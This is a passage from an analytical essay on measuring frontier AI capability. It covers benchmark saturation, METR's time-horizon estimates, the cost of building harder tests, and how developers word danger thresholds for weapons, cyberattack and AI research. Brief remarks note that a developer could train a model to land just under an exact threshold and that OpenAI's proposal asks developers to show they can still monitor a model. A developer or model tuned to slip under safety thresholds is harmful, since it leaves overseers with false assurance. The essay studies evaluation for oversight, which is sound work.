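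FrontierMath also allows a small check for leaks, because OpenAI, which funded it, can see some of the problems but not others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems the company could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if access had raised the score. With so few problems, the comparison could still have missed a modest benefit from access.

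### How long hard benchmarks lasted

The table shows three benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra scored close to perfect under at least one test setup. The September 2026 scores are from OpenAI's announcement unless noted otherwise. The launch score for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test GPQA, comes from Akhtar and colleagues, and the early score for FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the model must work out. Its launch score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and its score under the standard setup from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

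| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | September 2026 score | Time since launch | Change in tasks or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 96.0% | 34 months | No change of questions reported; prompts and computing budgets may differ |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 13%, some months after launch | 97.6% | 14 months | Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 |
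| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 99.9% with OpenAI's setup; 62.7% with the standard one | 6 months | OpenAI changed two settings in the software that runs the model |

The times are upper limits on how long each benchmark took to saturate, since an earlier model may already have come close. They get shorter down the table, but three benchmarks picked because models beat them can't establish a trend. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, before two of the three, yet the best score in OpenAI's comparison was only 65.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the exam in its main index in October 2026 with a refined set of 1,000 questions.

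Whether a test is saturated can depend on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which is still in the informative middle of the range, and 99.9% with another, which is saturated. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers' models because every model gets the same software. The higher score matters more for estimating an upper limit on capability, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could also choose the setup in which it works best.

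## Whether new tests keep pace with AI progress

A saturated test does little harm if testers have a harder one ready. Whether AI progress is outrunning measurement therefore depends on whether models saturate tests faster than people can build harder ones. METR's work on time horizons is useful for comparing these rates because METR has published both its scores and the history of its efforts to extend the test.

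### Measuring difficulty in human hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR estimates time horizons using tasks in software engineering and AI research. It works out how long a skilled person needs for each task, then has models attempt the same tasks and uses a program to score their answers.

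Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, much like the curve for an ordinary test, except that the logarithm of human working time takes the place of difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ H − log₂ T)))

As before, p is the probability of success and a is the slope. T is the time a person needs for the task, and H is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is 0.5 when T equals H.

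Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success double each time task length halves (a slope of about 0.69). It would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore cuts the model's horizon from 16 hours to four.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two days, since the employee's work may be very different from METR's tasks.

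### Why the estimates became less certain in 2026

To estimate H, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision of the test, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the revision, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from about 3 to 12 hours.

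The gain lasted about a month, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that the next record-holder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated horizon of roughly 16 hours. That was the upper limit of what the suite could measure, and the newsletter reports that METR again warned about noise.

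METR could be fairly confident that Opus 4.6's horizon was at least five hours, but the interval gave no useful upper limit. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 40 hours, this result couldn't have shown that the model was below it, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that. Lee also points out that the estimate was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from only two months earlier. The estimates were too noisy to show whether progress had really sped up.

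When there are few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down.

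The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Errors in these times weaken the measured link between a task's length and a model's success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For a strong model that completes most of the suite, the curve then falls to 50% at too long a task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

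Even the measured speed of AI progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. The January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. This came mostly from the change in the test, since METR was measuring largely the same models. The new figure is within the old one's confidence interval, so the two don't contradict each other.

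### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. They also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but they did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none of them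 useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models' judgment has also improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the report that none of the designs was useful. METR's bar may not require a design to be useful, or the news summary may be too blunt. Either way, the improvement over a year suggests that we shouldn't treat weak judgment as a stable limit.

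The longer tasks in the new suite are hard enough that strong models can fail again, and METR needs those failures to set an upper limit. The open-ended tasks partly address the complaint that METR tested only work with a clear right answer.

However, METR still has to estimate how long many tasks would take people, and this gets harder as the tasks get longer. Open-ended work also needs expert judges, who are slow, may disagree and can change their standards between one model and the next. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The suite also covers only software and AI research, so a model's time horizon on it doesn't put an upper limit on what the model knows about, say, growing a virus.

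Outside testers also often have little time with a new model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release in September to run five tasks, including one based on rated conceptual arguments. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it wasn't meant to check whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### The cost and delay of building harder tests

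If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and timed two specialists on each one, it would need 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled labour, the timings alone would cost $480,000. Twenty specialists working full-time could finish in four weeks, if METR could find them and nobody gave up on a task. Somebody would also have to write the tasks beforehand and check afterwards that the scoring is fair.

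If horizons grow tenfold in a year, next year's tasks have to be ten times as long. The same exercise would then take 32,000 hours and cost $4.8 million, and the same twenty people would need 40 weeks. Hiring more specialists could shorten the exercise, but not any single task. Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, and by then the models' horizon would be ten times as long. Testers will therefore have to rely increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people, as METR already does for most of its long tasks.

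How long a new suite lasts depends on how far its longest tasks reach beyond the models' current horizon:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(reach) − building time

A test suite that reaches 16 times the current horizon covers four doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reach the end of that range in about 14 months. A suite that takes six months to build therefore has only about eight months of use left when it comes out. Doubling its reach to 32 times the current horizon would add only 3.6 months. In practice, the suite stops giving a tight upper limit on a model's horizon sooner, because the confidence interval widens well before models can do the longest tasks.

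The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Four doublings take 17 months at 131 days each, METR's January figure for the period since 2023, but less than 12 months at 89 days each, its figure for the period since 2024. The time would shrink again if progress sped up further. METR judged in November that this had happened at Anthropic, with progress reaching very roughly twice the pace of earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

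Tests can keep pace in principle if their builders aim far enough ahead and start on the next suite before models exhaust the current one. METR's record in 2026 shows how hard this is. Its January suite was nearly saturated in February, but the update didn't come until November. In between, METR had no published suite that could put a tight upper limit on the strongest models' time horizons.

Tests designed for future models can still be too easy if forecasts of AI progress are too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She now guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it, and doubted that her colleagues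 could create similar new tasks that would measure models through the end of the year. The tasks in a test suite built around her January forecast would have been too short.

AI could speed up the work of testers as well as developers, but so far it seems to help less with building tests than with much other research work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of the cases in which staff asked them to monitor a training run, but in only 29% of those in which staff asked them to create environments for training and evaluating models. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a summary of the company's figures by the Russian technology site iXBT. METR also had a poor opinion of the evaluations that models designed. If AI continues to help less with building tests, it will speed up the models' progress more than the tests'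 progress.

Another way to gain time is to use tasks without a maximum score. METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR compared how much an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same further improvement. The agent is cheaper up to a certain budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, and the person is cheaper beyond it.

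METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or some $2,500, to speed up training by 1%. It based this figure on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates, and stressed that it was very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

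In a public contest to speed up training, better models can keep posting better times until the training can't go any faster, and nobody has to write new tasks. Each record also makes the next improvement harder to find. But few dangerous abilities have a public, timed contest, so testers can't use this method everywhere.

### Whether the two rates have a common unit

Gregory Lewis objected in August 2026 that the rate at which models gain capability and the rate at which testers produce tasks have no common unit. Even capability gains have no natural scale. If we count in hours, a model whose time horizon rises from 16 to 32 hours has gained 16 times as much as one whose horizon rises from one hour to two. If we count in doublings, the gains are equal. The same results can therefore show explosive growth on one scale and steady progress on the other, and we can't determine from the data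 which scale is right.

Measuring everything in human hours doesn't fully solve this, because different test suites give different hours for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12 hours, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, compared with METR's three and a half minutes or so. METR's figures imply a 200-fold increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, while the WeirdML figures imply a 94-fold increase. That is 7.6 doublings against 6.6, so the two sets of results are much closer on the trend than on any one model.

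Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which scores models and benchmarks on a single scale, can partly show whether new tests are keeping pace. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If someone built a benchmark 20 points harder than one the best current model could half solve, models would half solve it in about 17 months at Epoch AI's rate. New tests would keep pace if the difficulty of the hardest available benchmark also rose by 14 points a year.

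The index also agrees fairly well with METR's horizons. By one rule of thumb, a five-point rise in the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rose 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points a year, about every 3.7 months. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models in METR's sample.

The index has two drawbacks for judging danger. Epoch AI can place a benchmark on the scale only after some models have scored above zero on it, so the index cannot show how far current models are from solving a new test on which they all score zero. The index also averages over many kinds of work, while a danger threshold concerns one ability, which may advance faster or slower than the average.

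Lewis's objection is much weaker if we compare how long a test lasts with how long its replacement takes to build. Both are measured in months, so the comparison requires no scale of capability. METR's January suite lasted about one month, and its replacement took about nine more. By that measure, progress did outrun METR's test in 2026. One suite doesn't show that every kind of testing is falling behind, but it does show that the question can be answered.

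### Benchmarks and real work

Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, and that more realistic tests wouldn't need to advance so quickly. In a November 2026 essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam compared METR's time horizons with records of how AI agents perform on work given to them by staff at OpenAI and Google. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He added that the gap was growing.

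The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the models' favour, because Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google published data for only one period, so its figure can't show whether its agents are improving.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can get a rough time horizon for each month by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through that month's two points.

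| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success, from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success, from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% closely matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, because two points can't fix a curve precisely and this one leaves out his adjustment. His claim about slow growth also holds at 80%, where the horizon barely moved in seven months. At 50%, however, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but not drastically. Whether real work lags far behind the benchmark trend therefore depends heavily on the success rate used.

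A likely reason for the difference is that some requests fail however capable the model is, for example because the agent lacks access to a file. These failures hold down the success rate on short tasks even as models get better at long ones, just as broken questions hold down a strong model's benchmark score. Naam allowed for such failures and found that his conclusions hardly changed, but the size of the allowance is uncertain.

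OpenAI's success rates also depend on what counts as a success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the rates as covering tasks that agents complete without human intervention. If a researcher steps in once to correct an agent, the agent hasn't succeeded on its own, even if it did nearly all the work. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

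OpenAI's hours are also estimates, and they may not be comparable to METR's. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and METR estimates that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, this difference alone could shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam replies that the gap is much bigger than tenfold, but part of the remaining threefold gap could come from how OpenAI counts successes.

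According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that its staff may also have delegated different work as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if staff began to hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned what the agents are good at and delegated more of that. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

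METR had described many of these limits itself. *Against the METR graph*, a highly critical article by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, which excludes most work that depends on judgment. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, few tasks require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could soon replace large numbers of workers.

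Naam's criticism goes too far, because OpenAI's agents also improved a great deal on messy real tasks over the same period, so the benchmark was measuring some real improvement. The criticism applies better to people who read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. METR's horizon measures performance on one kind of task, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on work from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier to check. The evidence partly supports the explanation that scores overstate ability. They overstate it for ordinary research work, but nobody has established by how much.

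For danger thresholds, the size of that factor depends on the dangerous task. Someone who can tell at once whether an attempt has worked doesn't need 80% reliability. At a success rate of 35%, five independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, although a model that fails once is probably more likely to fail again. People breaking into a computer can often tell right away whether an attempt has worked, so METR's clean, checkable tasks may resemble that work more closely than OpenAI's office tasks do. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, and a failed attempt may use up weeks and materials. The low success rates in OpenAI's records are therefore more reassuring about dangerous laboratory work than about computer break-ins.

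## What makes a danger threshold well defined

A harder test gives a better estimate of a model's capability, c, but developers also need to know where the threshold, t, lies. The banknote company's one-sentence threshold is hard to apply, although it sounds clear. A model reaches it if it can guide a person with no printing experience to make banknotes that a shop will accept.

### The parts of a threshold

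The company would have to specify the harm, the actor, the baseline, the size of the increase, the conditions of use and the observation that counts as crossing the threshold.

The company has to decide which harm its threshold covers, because one forged note costs a shopkeeper $20, while ten thousand a month might worry a central bank. It also has to describe the actor more precisely than "no printing experience", which covers both a retired graphic designer and a plumber.

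The baseline is what the actor could do without the model. In the company's trial, the comparison group had the internet, and five of its 30 members succeeded without the model. Without the internet, perhaps none of them would have, and the measured uplift from the same model would have been larger.

The size of the increase needs to be given in either absolute or relative terms. A rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% is an increase of ten percentage points, or a 50% relative increase. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is a tenfold increase, but less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Whether such a rise matters depends on how many people will try.

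The conditions of use include the time, money and equipment available, whether the filters are on, and how many attempts people get. In the earlier 20-step example, allowing a second attempt at each step raised the chance of finishing from 12% to about 82%, with no change in the model.

Finally, the company has to decide what result would count as crossing the threshold. Its trial gave an uplift of 13 points, with an interval from −8 to +34. If the threshold is 10 points, the model has crossed it by the best estimate, but not if the whole interval has to lie above 10. Either rule is defensible, but the company should choose one before it sees the result.

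A fuller threshold might be that the model, with its filters off, raises by at least 10 percentage points the share of untrained adults who can make 100 passable counterfeit banknotes in three months with $5,000 of equipment. The comparison group would have the internet but no AI, and the increase would be the best estimate from a trial of at least 1,000 people. This definition is clumsy, and people could argue about every number in it, but two strangers could apply it and usually agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

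### How three developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, which is one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It requires them even during development if a model is Critical, meaning that it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons.

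Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions in September 2025. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which are meant to trigger a proportionate response before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The tables below use Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording. "Open" means the threshold's wording doesn't settle the point.

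For chemical and biological weapons, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Part | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Known biological or chemical threats | A novel threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or an AI-made regulated or novel threat | "Catastrophic damages", no figure | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extra expected harm "at severe scale", no figure |
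| Actor | Novice with a basic relevant background | An expert, or the model with no human help | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Open | Open | The best AI models of 2023 | Open |
| Size of increase | "Meaningful" help that enables the novice; otherwise open | From unable to able | "Significantly help"; otherwise open | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists | Enough to add severe harm; otherwise open |
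| Conditions of use | Open | Tools and equipment connected, for the version with no human help | Open | The whole task, from design to release | Reference scenarios, not described |
| What counts as crossing | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Other parts of OpenAI's framework narrow some of the gaps. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also tracks only dangers that people couldn't already bring about with the tools that existed at a comparison date, and gives 2021 as an example of that date.

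A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves, but the choice of date matters. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a model's uplift is smaller when measured against the best AI of that year than against the tools of 2021.

The last row shows the most serious gap. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for harm, but its thresholds don't include a test or a score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because it didn't specify the level of assurance.

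The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers:

| Part | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or much faster progress | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or much faster progress | AI use has sped up progress |
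| Baseline | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Progress in 2024 | The pace expected without much AI help, and the fastest such pace over three model generations | Historical rates |
| Size of increase | Open | One model generation in a fifth of the time | Twice the rate | "Substantially"; otherwise open |
| Duration | Open | Several months | Open, but the trend must seem likely to accelerate further | Open |
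| What counts as crossing | Open | Open for the agent; observed speed for progress | Observed or expected speed | Observed effect, otherwise open |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are choices, as drink-driving limits are. If we ignore their different baselines, a company progressing three times as fast as before would be over Anthropic's threshold but under OpenAI's.

Summarising a detailed threshold can make it looser. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack includes working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems, without human intervention. When OpenAI declared that its Astra model had crossed this threshold, *Path to Astra* described it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This version omits the severity levels, and a model that needed human guidance on some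 steps could still meet it. The change may only be meant to simplify the language for the public, but a reader can't tell which version the assessors used.

### What "significantly" and "meaningfully" do

These words exclude trivial help. Almost any chatbot can help a chemist a little, for example by correcting spelling, and a threshold that every model crosses is useless. The words also let a developer publish a threshold before it knows what number to put in it, but somebody must then choose the number later, possibly after seeing the test results.

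OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "significantly" twice in describing cyber risk, once for lowering barriers to entry and once for increasing potential impact. If a model halves the time an attack takes, one assessor may call that significant and another may say that time was never the obstacle. Neither can use the definition to show that the other is wrong.

Readers may also mistakenly take "significant" in its statistical sense, in which a result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. That depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. The banknote company's uplift of 13 points was not statistically significant with 30 people in each group, but a rise from 20% to 21% usually would be with 26,000 in each.

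A vaguely worded threshold can cover cases that nobody foresaw, while a developer could train a model to land just under an exact figure. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day, but judges publish their reasons, later courts follow earlier decisions, and the parties don't judge their own cases. None of these protections is guaranteed when a developer decides what "significantly" means for its own model.

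### The heap paradox

An old puzzle about words like these is usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus, in the fourth century BC. A million grains of sand make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. If we apply the second statement 999,999 times, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument applies to uplift. A rise of 0.1 percentage points isn't significant, and adding another 0.1 can't make an insignificant rise significant. So a rise of 50 points, which takes 499 such additions, isn't significant either.

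Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that even a vague word like "heap" has a sharp boundary. Some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, but we can't know which. The meaning of "heap" depends on how millions of people use the word, and if they used it slightly differently, the boundary would move without our noticing. We can know that a pile is a heap only if it clears the boundary by a margin for error, because we would make the same judgment about a pile just on the other side. On this view, a developer should report that a model is below a vague threshold only when it is well below. Better tests would reduce uncertainty about the model, but not about where the word's boundary lies.

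Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) develops an alternative in which there is no fact of the matter within a certain range. We could make "significant uplift" precise in many acceptable ways, for example by drawing the line anywhere from 5 to 20 points. A 2-point uplift is then significant under none of them, and a 30-point uplift is significant under all of them. A 13-point uplift is significant under some but not others, so the claim that it is significant is neither true nor false.

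A safety rule built on this view needs three verdicts: below the threshold, above it, and in between. The developer has to say in advance which safeguards apply to the middle verdict. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology looks like a middle verdict, though it also reflects missing evidence, which is a different problem. The boundaries of the middle range are also vague, so the developer still has to draw sharp lines, but their exact placement matters less.

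The remaining response is to stipulate a line. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that is close enough to the original and more useful, as scientists replaced "warm" with temperature. If we stipulate that a significant uplift is 10 points or more, the heap argument stops at 9.9, and we don't have to believe that anything special happens there.

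Stipulating a line is the most practical answer for a safety rule, because the person applying the rule needs a decision even if the wording doesn't settle the case. Anthropic does some of this in footnotes, where it defines "a small number" of specialists as "hundreds". But a stipulated line is only as good as the reasons for putting it there, and over time it can stop matching the harm it was meant to prevent.

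### Sharp lines with a loose connection to harm

Lawmakers have stipulated such a line for training compute, the number of arithmetical operations it takes to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

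Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its weights) on 16 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Adding one trillion tokens raises the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, without any test that a model could saturate. But the last trillion tokens of training are unlikely to be what makes a model dangerous. The link between training compute and harm also weakens over time. If better methods cut the operations needed for the same result to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and an equally capable model would fall below California's threshold. Operators can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer.

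*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and advises against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. This seems right. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter, since a developer can respond to a crossing by running more tests.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

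perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. There is no pass mark at which the measure saturates, though the unpredictability of the text limits how low perplexity can go.

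OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but has not proposed a number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes, because they come from its internal code.

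A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this, since a developer whose model crossed the first threshold would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model. This makes perplexity another filter, which developers would use to decide when to examine a model more closely. Someone would still have to decide what level of, for example, weapons ability is too much.

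### Starting from acceptable risk

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes deciding first how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The developer would then work backwards to the capability that would produce that much risk. This gives a reason for setting the capability threshold t at a particular level, which most published thresholds lack.

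In a simplified version for weapons, the calculation is

extra expected deaths per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

N is the number of attempts each year, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the model, and D is the number of deaths per success. Suppose a government will accept at most 10 extra expected deaths a year. If there are 50 attempts a year and a success kills 10,000 people, the largest acceptable uplift (p₁ − p₀) is 0.002 percentage points, or one extra success in 50,000 attempts. If there are five attempts a year and a success kills 1,000 people, the limit is 0.2 percentage points, a hundred times as much.

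Nobody knows N or D to within a factor of ten. Aircraft engineers can use data from millions of flights to estimate how often a part fails, but there have been very few serious attempts at biological terrorism, and attackers change their plans when defences change. The worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm and have the least data. Even with exact figures for N and D, no feasible trial with volunteers could detect an uplift of one in 50,000.

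Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that these risk estimates aren't reliable enough for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The exercise is still useful when the numbers are poor, because it shows what people disagree about. Two experts who want different thresholds may agree about the model but disagree about how many terrorists there are. Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to extra expected harm at severe scale, already has the form of a risk threshold but doesn't include a figure. The company says its assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

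### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

All twelve safety frameworks in METR's survey have a policy for updates, so revision is normal. Changes to Anthropic's framework are the easiest to follow because the company publishes its old versions and marked-up comparisons for many of them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came close to stating what would count as crossing the threshold. A model would need tougher safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, measured by a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. But the listed tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it had replaced them without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether such a change required an update.

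Version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that triggered further testing. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't require the tougher safeguards. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance and dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer, because evaluators couldn't predict capabilities well enough to say how large the buffer should be. It promised instead to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

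The same version added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could automate an entry-level researcher's job or dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic defined that speed as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing in a year. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the two abilities into separate thresholds and added a weapons threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes.

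The research threshold has since changed several times. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic reports that readers pointed out this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified AI progress. The two can differ greatly, since twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce results twice as fast.

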